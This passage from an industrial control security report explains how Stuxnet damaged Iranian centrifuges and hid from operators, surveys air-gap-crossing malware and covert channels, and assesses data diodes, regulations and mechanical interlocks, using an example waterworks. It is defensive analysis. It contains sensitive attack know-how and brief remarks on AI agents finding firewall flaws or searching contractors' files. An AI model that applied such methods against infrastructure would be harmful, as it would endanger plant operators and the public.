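Albright and colleagues put the limit for the aluminium rotor at about 440 to 450. Stress in the wall of a spinning rotor rises with the square of the speed, so a third more speed means about three-quarters more stress. The slowdown was also dangerous, because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its working speed and can break each time it passes through one of them, whether slowing down or speeding back up.

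The centrifuges may never have reached the commanded speeds, because heavy rotors take time to respond. Albright and colleagues thought 15 minutes might be too short to reach 1,410 hertz, though the speed could still have been high enough to destroy a centrifuge. They also thought the slowdown might lower the frequency by less than 200 hertz before it ended. Langner, by contrast, describes the same attack as bringing the rotors almost to a standstill. The code shows only the commands, and the only full record of how the centrifuges responded is in Iran.

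Langner points out that only the valve attack used the well-known trick of replaying recorded readings. The cruder attack on the motors suspended the PLC's legitimate program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read that memory would have kept showing the last normal speed, which would have looked right because the speed hardly ever changed in normal operation.

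To stay hidden, the code also switched off the frequency converter warnings that should have alerted operators to a change in speed. It hid its changes to the PLC, so an engineer who checked the program from an infected workstation would have seen only the original. Langner thought that experienced staff might have heard the slowdown if they had taken off their protective headsets in the centrifuge hall. Listening to the machines directly would have been like testing the example waterworks' chlorine with a handheld kit while the screen shows a steady 1.0.

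### Why the protection system did not help

The 2007 version of Stuxnet took over the Cascade Protection System, which was supposed to protect the centrifuges. The system ran on ordinary PLCs, which accepted new programs from an engineering workstation. Once Stuxnet had reprogrammed them, the system's logic received false readings and its commands to the valves had no effect. The attackers used the plant's safety valves to do the damage. A pressure-limiting device that accepted no digital commands might still have worked.

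The attack on the motors did not interfere with the protection system. Symantec's researchers told Albright and colleagues that they had found no code to stop the plant from quickly emptying gas from the centrifuges in an emergency. The system could therefore have isolated broken machines and perhaps saved some others. But it responded to vibration and pressure, so it may have acted only once rotors were already failing.

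A separate safety system provides less protection than it appears to if engineers program it from the same laptop they use for everything else. At the example waterworks, an intruder who gets onto a shared laptop could change the pump's program and later the safety controller's.

### How many centrifuges broke

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The estimate comes from Albright and colleagues, who relied on reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges there by November 2009. By late January 2010, it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, and those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines around that time, presumably because they had broken.

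Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges could fail in a normal year, or up to about 220 in three months at a plant of this size. A loss of 1,000 stands out even for such unreliable machines. The timing also fits Stuxnet, because the first infections at contractors date from June 2009, and the number of cascades enriching uranium in the affected section fell from 12 that month to six in November. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, later admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

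But nobody has published direct evidence from the plant's controllers that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter that the code looked for. Poor manufacturing could also explain the losses, though it would be odd for badly made centrifuges to run for months before failing together. Langner noted that there was no information on how many controllers the worm had infected, and that the problems in the IAEA's reports could in theory have had a completely different cause. Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced, some of which would have broken anyway.

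Iran kept enriching uranium despite the damage. Its output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, although it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have been able to produce. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a later draft by the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. Langner estimated that the worm set the programme back two years. A setback that long is hard to reconcile with a growing stockpile unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. Iran also had 5,000 spare centrifuges in stock in the summer of 2010, when it was running about 4,000.

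### What the air gap did at Natanz

Langner listed the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet as one sign that people had not understood the attack. He has a point, since the air gap did not keep the code out, though it did affect how the attackers had to work.

The attackers needed to know the plant in great detail beforehand, including which valves belonged to which stage, how the pressure controllers worked and what normal readings looked like, because they could not count on exploring it live or adjusting the attack as they went. They also had to test the code. Langner is convinced that this required a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges behave quite differently. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers may have needed six months, along with many other people for testing and management.

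Much of this effort went into making damage look like ordinary wear, a step that a less secretive attacker could skip. Langner also warned that most power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of vendors. Attackers could study that equipment elsewhere and reuse what they learned at many sites. Unusual equipment gives a plant some protection, but owners of standard equipment shouldn't expect an air gap to provide the same protection.

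Information about the offline plant was also stored on connected computers. Kaspersky pointed out that Foolad Technic must have had drawings and plans of many large Iranian industrial sites on its network, and Stuxnet collected engineering project files from the computers it infected. An air gap around a plant does not protect the copies of its design that contractors keep on connected computers, where a human intruder or an AI agent could look for them.

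The gap may also have helped expose the operation. To cross it, the attackers had to rely on a worm that spread until it reached the right laptop, and they could not control where else it went. On 24 April 2010 it passed from Behpajooh to what was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and from there to thousands of computers. By July this branch of the infection had reached Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws for the spread. Langner says contractors carried the worm to their other clients and remote connections between companies took it abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz. The variant responsible for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced dates from March 2010, after Iran had disconnected the damaged cascades, so the discovery came too late to prevent the main losses that analysts attribute to Stuxnet.

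### Seventeen tools for crossing air gaps

Stuxnet is unusual even among malicious programs that cross air gaps. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known toolsets for attacking isolated networks, which had appeared over about 15 years. It called them frameworks because most consist of several programs that work together. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Each was the work of a well-resourced group, typically one backed by a government.

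All of them also did some form of spying, including Stuxnet, which collected project files as well as sabotaging equipment, as SecurityWeek noted. ESET mentions sabotage in at least one case, and Stuxnet is the obvious one. The others were meant to steal documents and similar information.

Most of these frameworks have one part that runs on an internet-connected computer and another that runs on an isolated one. The attackers first infect the connected computer, often through a malicious email. When someone plugs a USB drive into it, the software copies itself to the drive. The same person later plugs the drive into an isolated computer, and the code runs there, either automatically or because the user opens what looks like an ordinary file. It gathers documents and hides them on the drive, and the connected computer sends them to the attackers the next time someone plugs the drive into it.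 A smaller number have no part for a connected computer and depend on a person on site who prepares the drive and collects the results.

About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so the attackers had to decide in advance what the code should look for and could not update it or give it new orders afterwards. This limit would not necessarily prevent sabotage at an industrial plant, because the malicious code has already crossed the air gap by the time it sends anything out. A program built to damage a pump could do so without receiving another message.

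The other half could also carry commands into the isolated network, though most accepted only a few, such as an order to copy certain kinds of file or run a program from the drive. If an engineer takes the same USB drive from the office to the example waterworks every Monday and brings it back that afternoon, an attacker who has infected computers at both ends can send one command and receive one reply per week. That is too slow to respond to an operator who notices a problem and takes over the pump, but fast enough to learn the plant's routine over several months, write a harmful program to suit it and send it in.

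Because the frameworks were so alike, ordinary precautions would have disrupted many of them. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or abused Windows' feature for starting programs automatically from a drive. ESET advised owners to disable USB ports where possible, clean drives before use and stop programs on removable drives from running. These measures would have been less effective against the 2007 version of Stuxnet, which hid in project files that engineers needed to open. A plant must accept some new control programs to change how its PLCs work, so it can't block them all as it can unknown programs on a USB drive.

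### Two later campaigns

Two campaigns made public since ESET's comparison fit the same pattern. ESET's *Mind the (air) gap* describes an August 2019 attack by the group GoldenJackal on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. One of the group's tools delivered programs to isolated computers on USB drives, another gave the attackers remote control of infected machines, and a third collected files and sent them out. ESET could not determine how the attackers first got in.

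From May 2022 to March 2024, GoldenJackal targeted a government organisation in the European Union with a completely new set of tools. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) explains that the group used some infected computers to collect and sort files, some to pass on commands and settings, and others to send the stolen material out. The group had built two separate sets of tools for isolated systems within five years. It evidently thought that air gaps were worth a lot of work to cross and that it could expect to meet them again.

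*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign called Ruby Jumper, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributed to a North Korean state-backed group. It too attacked Windows computers and used removable drives. One program spread the infection by hiding the files on a drive and putting malicious shortcuts with the same names in their place. Another used the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. The final tools could record keystrokes, sound and video.

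Park's evidence comes from the attackers' tools, and Park does not identify any isolated network that they entered. The only clue to their targets is a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The group clearly prepared to cross air gaps, but whether it succeeded is not publicly known.

Both campaigns fit the earlier pattern of using USB drives to spy on Windows systems. Ruby Jumper's two-way channel shows that attackers still build tools to send commands into isolated networks. Neither campaign involved a known attempt to control industrial equipment.

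### Sound, light and radio

Research on covert channels across air gaps gets far more attention than USB drives do. A computer gives off sound, light, heat and radio waves as it works, and software can vary some of these to send a message. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many such channels. In October 2026 researchers presented another, called SPECTER, which uses a computer's ability to control the power to its USB ports. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, reports that it can leak data through changes in how a phone charges, among other signals.

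A covert channel can work only after the computer has been infected. SPECTER, for example, leaks data from PCs that an attacker has already compromised. The channel gives malicious code another way to communicate, but the attacker still needs a way to bring that code in, such as a USB drive, a contractor or an insider.

Most of these channels carry data outwards, since almost any computer produces some signal that software can vary. To receive a message, the isolated computer needs something that can detect it, such as a microphone or camera, and software listening for it. Many industrial controllers have neither. A channel that only leaks data could reveal the example waterworks' setpoints and alarm limits to someone nearby, but could not change them.

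Low speed is less reassuring when a channel can carry data into the isolated system. At ten bits per second, a one-megabyte file (eight million bits) would take more than nine days to send, so a channel that slow would be nearly useless for stealing drawings. But a 40-bit command to start an attack, sent to code already inside, would take only four seconds. Owners of isolated control computers therefore have good reason to remove any microphone or wireless receiver, however slow the channel might be.

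Despite years of demonstrations, ESET found no publicly disclosed and analysed attack that used a covert channel of this kind. It knew of alleged sightings, but none that other experts could examine. GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper both relied on removable drives, and SPECTER was a demonstration by researchers, so none of them changes this finding. ESET advised dealing with the methods attackers actually use before spending money on shielding. That seems right for most plants, because attackers have little reason to try something as difficult as sending data by sound while people keep carrying USB drives in and out.

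### The cases nobody has counted

The public record is too incomplete to show how often air gaps work. Security companies discover most malicious software through reports that their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no such reports, which ESET called a significant blind spot. Several of the 17 frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them. SecurityWeek noted that nobody had publicly described one dating from 2005 until 2014.

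Three of the 17 tools on ESET's list are known only from a leak. Vault 7, a collection of secret CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017, describes them as in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET has never found a copy of any of them on a victim's computer. Since about a sixth of the known tools came to light only through a leak, there are probably others that neither a leak nor a security company has revealed.

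Failed attempts are also mostly missing from the public record. An infected USB drive that a guard confiscates, or that nobody plugs in, rarely leads to a published report, and nobody counts the attackers who gave up when they learned that a plant had no network connection. The 17 known malware frameworks are therefore not enough to tell whether an air gap stops half of all serious attempts or 99 in 100.

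ESET's comparison counted only software that communicated with its makers across the gap, either in both directions or only outwards. It would have excluded a program that someone carried in, that damaged equipment and that never reported back. The finding that all 17 frameworks were built for spying is therefore partly a result of how ESET chose them. Spying may also be more common because governments always want secrets but seldom want to break another country's machinery in peacetime, though that could change in a war.

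Sabotage can also pass for ordinary failure. Iran expected its centrifuges to break, so broken centrifuges were weak evidence of an attack. In 2007, someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Analysts worked out its purpose only after later variants, which still contained the early version's valve attack but didn't use it, had spread around the world. Langner thinks that without those variants, the early version might never have been identified.

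## Data diodes and unidirectional gateways

Unlike an air gap, a data diode that only lets data out of a plant allows the office to keep receiving live figures and an outside company to keep watching for signs of an attack.

Most public descriptions of these products come from the companies that sell them, and those companies disagree about the names. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways* quotes a NIST definition in which a unidirectional gateway combines one-way hardware with software that copies databases and imitates servers. A competitor's paper, Owl Cyber Defense's *Data Diodes and “Unidirectional Gateways”*, says vendors coined "unidirectional gateway" for products that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes. NIST's definition is more useful because it separates the part that blocks messages from the part that makes the data usable. "Data diode"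 here means the hardware, and "gateway" means a diode with its software.

### A light source, a detector and no way back

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction, with a light source and a detector at each end. A data diode has only one fibre, with a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side.

*OPSWAT Security Target* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes how the vendor OPSWAT builds its one-way link. The sending unit has a laser, with reception disabled, and the receiving unit has a light sensor, with transmission disabled. An intruder who completely controls the receiving computer therefore has no light source to signal with, and the sending unit has no working sensor to pick up a signal.

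A basic data diode is simple enough to build at home. In *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Scott (2015) priced the parts at $110, with two copper-to-fibre converters at $45 each and a $20 cable. Industrial gateways cost more than $100,000 at the time. Much of the difference presumably paid for software and support, since a bare diode is almost useless to a modern plant.

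### Rebuilding the database outside

Most network software uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which requires replies. Before sending data, a computer sends a request to connect, waits for an answer and confirms that the answer arrived. Across a diode pointing out of the plant, the request gets through but the answer can't return, so the sender retries a few times and then stops. Even after a connection is open, TCP uses acknowledgements to determine which data to resend. Some simpler protocols send data without waiting, but Scott notes that most programs built on them also expect some reply.

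A gateway gets around this by ending the normal connection on each side of the diode. Suppose the example waterworks records a chlorine reading of 0.98 at 14:05:

1. Software on the sending side connects to the plant's data historian in the usual way and collects the new reading.
2. It strips off the addresses and other connection details, leaving the reading, its time and a label.
3. The laser sends these across the fibre.
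4. Software on the receiving side checks the data and writes the reading into a second historian on the office network.
5. An engineer in the office opens a chart, and the office computer requests the data from this second historian over an ordinary two-way connection.

An engineer may not notice the difference between the copy and the live servers. Waterfall Security's *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter* says users will get the same data from both. This is true only for data that someone has chosen to copy, and only if nothing is lost on the way. An engineer who wants a reading that the gateway doesn't send can't request it through the diode and has to ask someone at the plant.

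Owl Cyber Defense (2019) describes this arrangement at a nuclear facility, where its diodes copied the historian and data from important control equipment to the corporate network. The company, a vendor describing its own customer, reports that this removed all inbound access to the plant's networks. One-way hardware would have that effect if no other links existed.

### Sending data without acknowledgements

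Networks divide data into small blocks called packets. Suppose a large plant sends a million packets an hour through its diode, and the link loses one in 100,000:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 packets lost per hour

TCP would notice the losses and resend the packets, but the sending side of a diode never learns that anything is missing. It can send every packet twice in advance. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion:

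1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 0.0001 packets lost per hour

That is one packet in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

However, real losses often come in bursts. If the receiving computer freezes for one second, it misses about 280 packets. If the sender transmits the two copies of each packet back to back, the receiving computer misses nearly all the second copies too. One such freeze a month would lose almost 4,000 times as much data as the calculation predicts. OPSWAT's product can send data over two fibres at once, which helps if a fibre breaks or a laser fails, but both fibres end at the same receiving computer, so the second one doesn't help when that computer freezes.

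Error-correcting codes do better than plain copies. The sender adds check data calculated from the original, and the receiver uses it to reconstruct what is missing. In a simple version, the sender adds one check packet to every ten data packets, and the receiver can rebuild any one of the eleven from the other ten. This adds 10% to the traffic, whereas sending every packet twice doubles it. If losses are independent, two packets from the same group would go missing about once in 1,800 hours. Stronger codes add more check packets and can repair more losses.

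A code of this kind still fails if a burst removes a whole group, so the sender also has to spread each group out in time. If the packets of a group leave two seconds apart, with packets from other groups in between, a one-second freeze removes at most one packet from each group, and the receiver can rebuild every lost packet. But it may have to wait up to 20 seconds to do so. No practical spacing would prevent data loss if the receiving computer were off for an afternoon.

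These losses are tolerable for most purposes. The data historian inside the plant still has the complete record. If the sender numbers its packets, the receiving software can detect a gap, and someone can phone the plant to ask for another transfer. Alarms need more care because a lost alarm looks the same as no alarm. A gateway can send a regular "still working" signal, so the office knows there is a problem if the signal stops.

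### Which way the diode points

The same hardware can protect a plant from commands or protect its secrets, depending on which way it points.

| Barrier | Commands from outside | Plant data going out | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Passes what its rules allow | Passes what its rules allow | Software |
| Outward diode | Blocks everything | Passes whatever the plant sends | No light path inwards |
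| Inward diode | Passes whatever outsiders send | Blocks everything | No light path outwards |

An outward diode stops anyone in the office network from using the link to command the plant or flood its network with traffic, but they can still read everything in the copied historian. Muhammad Ahmed (2023), in *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity*, accepts this limit but thinks a company's office systems usually protect the data well enough. That seems optimistic, since intruders often start in the office network, where the copy sits. Still, the owner loses much less if intruders can only read the data. If the gateway server at the Monterrey water utility had been a copy behind an outward diode, guessing its password would have given the attackers plant data but no route to the controllers.

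Armed forces and intelligence agencies often point the diode inwards, so that a secret network can receive files from the internet without leaking anything. A plant could use an inward diode to receive software updates or weather forecasts. The diode would keep an intruder from stealing the plant's data over that link, but it wouldn't stop a malicious command from entering. Fernández Otero argues that one-way flow also protects the receiving network from most attacks, because they need a response from the target. This protection is much weaker than blocking the message. Stuxnet damaged equipment without needing a response, and a single message with a new setpoint doesn't need one either.

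An owner who reports having "a data diode" has therefore not said whether outsiders can send the plant commands.

A firewall is more flexible than a diode facing either way, because it can let an engineer log in from home or admit an update on a particular evening. But its rules are only software settings, and attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through the firewalls. A firewall may also contain undiscovered flaws, so it would be a weaker barrier against an AI agent that is better than people at finding them. That skill would not help an agent send a signal in through an outward diode, which has no inward path.

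Scott nevertheless concludes that the drawbacks of diodes far outweigh the benefits in many cases, mainly because diodes break so much ordinary software. They also prevent remote control. With a diode, the waterworks supervisor could check from home whether a night-time alarm was false, which removes one reason to install a secret modem, but would still have to drive in if the alarm was real.

An outside security company has the same problem. It can receive the plant's logs through an outward diode and spot an intruder, but it can't disconnect the infected computer remotely, so it has to call someone at the plant.

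### Hard cases

Scott mentions products that enforce one-way traffic with software rules instead of a missing physical connection. Such a product is a firewall. It may block the same messages as a diode in normal operation, but anyone who can change its rules can reverse the permitted direction of traffic.

A wire that carries a single measurement as an electric current works much like a data diode, though it isn't sold as one. For example, the current might rise and fall with the chlorine level, and a meter in the office could display it. Interference on the wire could distort the reading, but the wire can't deliver a new program to the PLC. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, includes such analogue connections among the one-way methods for separating a plant's operation from outside monitoring and diagnosis. They are better suited to sending a few important readings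 than the full contents of a historian.

Owl sells a box that contains two diodes facing opposite ways, for customers who need two-way communication, and claims that this is the most secure way to share plant data. Each half is one-way, and the plant side must start any connection. Owl quotes an unnamed competitor's objection that most attacks are in the content of messages, which the box would pass on. Owl replies that its products end the original connection and don't forward TCP packets. This stops attacks that exploit the details of the connection, but a harmful setpoint or an infected file is still harmful after the software repackages it. Because the two diodes together make a two-way link, the plant's safety depends on the software that controls what may enter.

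That software can still be a good filter if its task is simple. Ahmed suggests a separate inward diode with much stricter controls for plants that need remote control or updates. The example waterworks could let in only one number a day, tomorrow's recommended chlorine setpoint, and reject anything outside 0.5 to 2. A program that checks one number is far easier to get right than a general firewall. But an intruder who controls the sender can still send 2 every day, so the inward diode remains a way to send commands to the plant even when the filter works perfectly.

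Connecting the two diodes to different outside networks doesn't necessarily help. One diode might send plant data to the office while the other brings in updates from a supplier. An intruder who can reach both the office and the supplier over the internet can then watch the plant through the first diode and send something in through the second.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer needs to log in for two hours a month to fix a fault, and the utility connects an ordinary cable around the diode each time. The cable is connected for only 24 hours a year, less than 0.3% of the time, but the risk is not proportionally small, because an intruder already in the manufacturer's network can wait for the connection, and any code that gets in stays after the cable is removed. As with an air gap, the protection lasts only while the cable is physically unplugged. Ahmed would have a policy of keeping a return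 path disabled most of the time, but this protection is weaker if software disables the path.

Finally, an AI model in the office might read the copied data and recommend a chlorine setpoint of 1.2, which an operator at the plant types in. The diode has worked as intended, since no network message went back, but the advice still changed what the pump does by way of the operator. The remaining protection depends on whether the operator checks the advice against something the model doesn't control, such as a handheld test kit.

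### Where rules call for one-way links

The binding regulation for American nuclear power plants requires operators to protect important digital systems against attack but leaves the method open. The rules are less strict than vendors suggest, although they are the usual example of a requirement to use diodes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives more detailed advice in Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published in January 2010 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* and revised in February 2023 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*.

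In the 2022 draft of that revision, NRC describes an acceptable design with five security levels. The most important systems are at level 4, so the numbering runs opposite to the Purdue model's. Data may flow only from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, and NRC prefers that hardware enforce the direction. As an exception, a system at a less secure level may start a connection to a more secure one if the operator justifies it with a security analysis. Updates to equipment behind a diode may take other routes as long as the operator checks them for known malicious code and makes sure that nobody alters them on the way. In practice this often means removable media, which is how malicious code has crossed air gaps.

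NRC's guides describe methods that its staff will accept, and operators may propose others, so Ahmed's statement that the guide requires one-way flow and hardware to enforce it is too strong. Once NRC has approved an operator's own security plan, though, inspectors check that the operator follows it. NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) provides for a week on site every three years. It lists firewalls, air gaps and one-way devices among the boundaries an operator may have used.

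The rules may become looser still. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, proposed replacing prescriptive security rules with ones that set goals and give operators more freedom in how to meet them. The proposal covers cybersecurity. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November. A draft guide issued alongside the proposal, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), states only that data diodes "may be used" to limit a boundary. It also anticipates remote operation, autonomous operation and AI. An operator who wants remote control would have to show that it opens no path for an attack with serious consequences. The draft guide covers an alternative set of requirements meant partly for new kinds of reactor. NRC has also released a draft second revision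 of Guide 5.71.

Outside the nuclear industry, one-way links are mostly optional. NIST's voluntary guide to OT security lists diodes among the components an owner can use. The international industrial security standard IEC 62443 requires physical as well as logical isolation of critical networks at its highest security level. Ahmed reads this as ruling out firewalls and allowing diodes, but most plants don't aim for that level.

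The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets security standards for the electricity grid, rewards one-way links but does not require them. Some of its rules apply only to equipment that outsiders can reach over a two-way network connection, and a diode that only lets data out removes that connection. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* advertises this as a way to avoid several duties, including the paperwork for firewall changes. Its only figure, an exemption from 21 of 26 rules, refers to the nuclear regulator, so it doesn't show how much a grid company would save.

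In 2014 France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Cybersecurity for Industrial Control Systems*, which sets out measures for three classes of system. According to *Industrial cybersecurity*, an analysis by the consultancy Wavestone, ANSSI banned remote maintenance for class 3, the most critical, because it reasoned that data should flow only one way. Binding rules for operators of vital services followed in 2016 and 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Strong security simplifies compliance for French operators of vital industry*. OPSWAT, which sells diodes and so has an interest in the claim, states that ANSSI often requires these operators to use certified diodes between class 3 networks and less secure ones.

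ANSSI replaced the 2014 measures in November 2025. The new version has four classes and 214 recommendations, most of which have a direct equivalent in the old one, according to Wavestone. The treatment of connections has changed more. The old guide mostly named devices such as firewalls and diodes, while the new one specifies which security functions, such as one-way transfer, a link needs, depending on the classes it joins and the direction of the data. This suits the problem better, because a diode achieves little if it is installed in the wrong direction.

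### What certification tests

Independent laboratories test many diodes under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product does, which threats it counters and what the vendor assumes about its surroundings. Evaluators check those claims, and the resulting assurance level, from 1 to 7, reflects how thoroughly they checked, not how much the product protects a plant. Ahmed reports that diodes certified at the highest level are on sale.

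OPSWAT's security target, written by Fernández Otero, aims for level 4 with stricter additions, including the most demanding grade of vulnerability testing. Its central claim is that information can flow only from the sending network to the receiving one. The evaluation covers the optical units and the programs that send and receive data across the fibre. It leaves out the web page used to configure the product and the software that communicates with the plant's historian and other equipment, so a buyer can't assume the whole gateway has been tested to the same standard.

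The security target also assumes that administrators with physical access won't try to get around the diode, that the equipment is in a secured room, and that the diode is the only connection between the two networks. The plant's owner has to make all three true, and the last is as hard to confirm as an air gap.

ANSSI's *Profil de protection d’une diode industrielle et de ses guichets* (2015) sets common requirements for an industrial diode and the servers on either side of it. Buyers can compare products more easily when vendors certify them against shared requirements than when each vendor writes its own. OPSWAT doesn't claim in its target to meet any shared profile.

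### Known weaknesses

In 2015 Scott knew of no reported case of anyone bypassing a data diode to get two-way traffic. This is encouraging, but it is old and weaker evidence than it sounds. Diodes were rare and expensive, so few researchers or attackers could get one to examine. Scott describes this as partly "security through obscurity". An operator whose diode failed would also have little reason to publicise it.

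The physical argument is stronger evidence than the clean record, but it covers only the optical link. Scott points out that most commercial gateways rely on Linux servers, which become vulnerable if nobody updates them. A flaw in the receiving server could let an intruder falsify the readings the office sees, but it would not give them a way into the plant. The sending server is harder to reach from outside because nothing comes in through the diode.

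The people who maintain the gateway can undo that protection. An administrator who has to configure both servers might connect them to the same management network for convenience. An intruder who took over the receiving server could then use that network to reach the sending server, and from there the plant. The router at the Polish wind farm had a similar weakness in its administration port. An owner checking a gateway should therefore trace every cable attached to the two servers, including those that carry no plant data.

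## Interlocks, key switches and other controls that take no network commands

An air gap or a data diode protects a plant only if its owner has found every other way in. A non-networked control still helps after an intruder gets through, because it limits what the equipment can do regardless of what the computers command. A physical feature sets that limit, such as the force of a spring, the wiring of a relay circuit, the position of a key in a lock or the width of a pipe. To change it, someone has to go to the equipment with a tool or a key.

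An owner can identify a control that takes no network commands by asking what would have to change for the limit to fail, and whether any message could make that change. For example, a dosing pump may have a menu for entering a maximum rate. If the PLC or an engineer's laptop can also write to that setting, a message can raise the maximum. No message can raise a limit set by the size of the pump's motor and piston.

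A safety instrumented system with a programmable controller fails this test. It may have its own sensors and wiring and no link to the rest of the plant, but a stored program controls when the process shuts down, and engineers load that program from a computer. Isolation makes the program harder to reach, but it can still be changed. The protection system at Natanz also used programmable controllers, which is why Stuxnet could take it over.

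### How the main types work

In a pressure relief valve, a spring holds a disc down over an opening in a vessel. The contents push up on the disc with a force equal to their pressure times the disc's area. Suppose the disc covers 10 square centimetres (0.001 square metres) and the pressure must not pass 10 bar (1,000,000 newtons per square metre):

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 newtons

If the spring pushes down with 1,000 newtons, pressure above 10 bar lifts the disc, and gas escapes until the pressure drops. A rupture disc also relieves pressure, but it does so by bursting, so it works only once.

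A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine from spinning too fast. A spring holds a small weight inside the spinning shaft, and the force pulling the weight outwards rises with the square of the speed. At 10% above normal speed, the force is 1.21 times as strong (1.1 × 1.1), which is enough to overcome the spring. The weight then moves out and strikes a latch, which releases a valve that cuts off the steam.

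*Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, from the process safety consultancy Kenexis, counts both devices as inherently safe against cyberattack. That is true of the devices themselves, but their protection also depends on the equipment around them. A command to close a motorised valve between a vessel and its relief valve would leave the vessel unprotected, so plants normally lock such valves open by hand. Many newer turbines also have electronic overspeed trips, which operators can test without running the machine dangerously fast. An electronic trip that runs a stored program has the same weakness as any other programmable safety controller.

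A hardwired trip circuit uses relays, which are switches that an electric coil opens and closes. At the example waterworks, the dosing pump might run only while current flows through a chain of three contacts, operated by the PLC, an emergency stop button and a flow switch. The pump stops if any contact opens or a wire breaks. The PLC can therefore stop the pump, but it can't start it while another contact is open. This holds only if the electrician wired the contacts one after another. If the PLC's contact is wired alongside the flow switch instead, the PLC can bypass the flow switch.

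A physical write-protect switch stops anyone from loading a new program into a controller. On many PLCs it is a key switch with positions such as "run", "program" and "remote". In "run", the controller executes its existing program and does not accept a new one. In "remote", engineers can change the mode from their software, so the key does not protect the controller from an intruder who has that software. The FBI therefore told owners of Rockwell controllers to choose "run".

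A controller with its key switch set to "run" usually still accepts new setpoints, because operators need to send them. The key therefore blocks reprogramming but doesn't stop an intruder from sending commands. A switch that physically breaks the circuit for writing to memory is a fully non-networked control. If the controller's software enforces the key's setting instead, a flaw in that software might let an intruder bypass it.

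### Capping the chlorine dose

The example waterworks shows how much a few cheap parts can achieve. The dose is the amount of chlorine pumped in an hour divided by the amount of water it goes into:

dose (milligrams per litre) = pump rate (litres per hour) × strength of the solution (grams per litre) ÷ flow (cubic metres per hour)

The normal dose is 1 milligram per litre (1 gram per cubic metre). With the present pump, a reprogrammed PLC could raise it to 10 milligrams per litre at full flow.

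Suppose the utility replaces it with a pump that cannot physically exceed 4 litres an hour. The highest dose at full flow is then:

4 × 100 ÷ 100 = 4 milligrams per litre

Customers would taste it, but the US limit for chlorine in drinking water is also 4 milligrams per litre, averaged over a year.

However, the pump limits only the chlorine, and the dose also depends on the water. An intruder who controls the PLC may control the inlet valve as well. If they cut the flow to 20 cubic metres an hour and leave the pump at its maximum, the dose becomes:

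4 × 100 ÷ 20 = 20 milligrams per litre

The pump has stayed within its limit throughout. At lower flows the dose would be higher still, with no upper bound as the flow approaches zero.

A local flow switch fixes this. It can be as simple as a paddle in the pipe that moving water holds against a contact. The utility sets it to open below 80 cubic metres an hour and wires it into the pump's power supply. The worst case is now the pump at full speed with the flow just above the switch's limit:

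4 × 100 ÷ 80 = 5 milligrams per litre

| Equipment | Highest pump rate (litres per hour) | Lowest flow considered (cubic metres per hour) | Highest dose (milligrams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pump | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Smaller pump | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Smaller pump and flow switch | 4 | 80 | 5 |

The flow switch has to be separate from the flow meter that the PLC already uses, because a reprogrammed PLC can ignore the meter's readings.

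The cap of 5 milligrams per litre also assumes that the solution contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre. If a supplier delivers it at 150, the cap rises to 4 × 150 ÷ 80 = 7.5. The safety system's chlorine analyser would catch this, because it measures the chlorine in the water and stops the pump at 3 milligrams per litre. The analyser sets a tighter limit and covers more kinds of mistake than the pump and flow switch, but those two still limit the dose if an intruder reprograms the safety controller.

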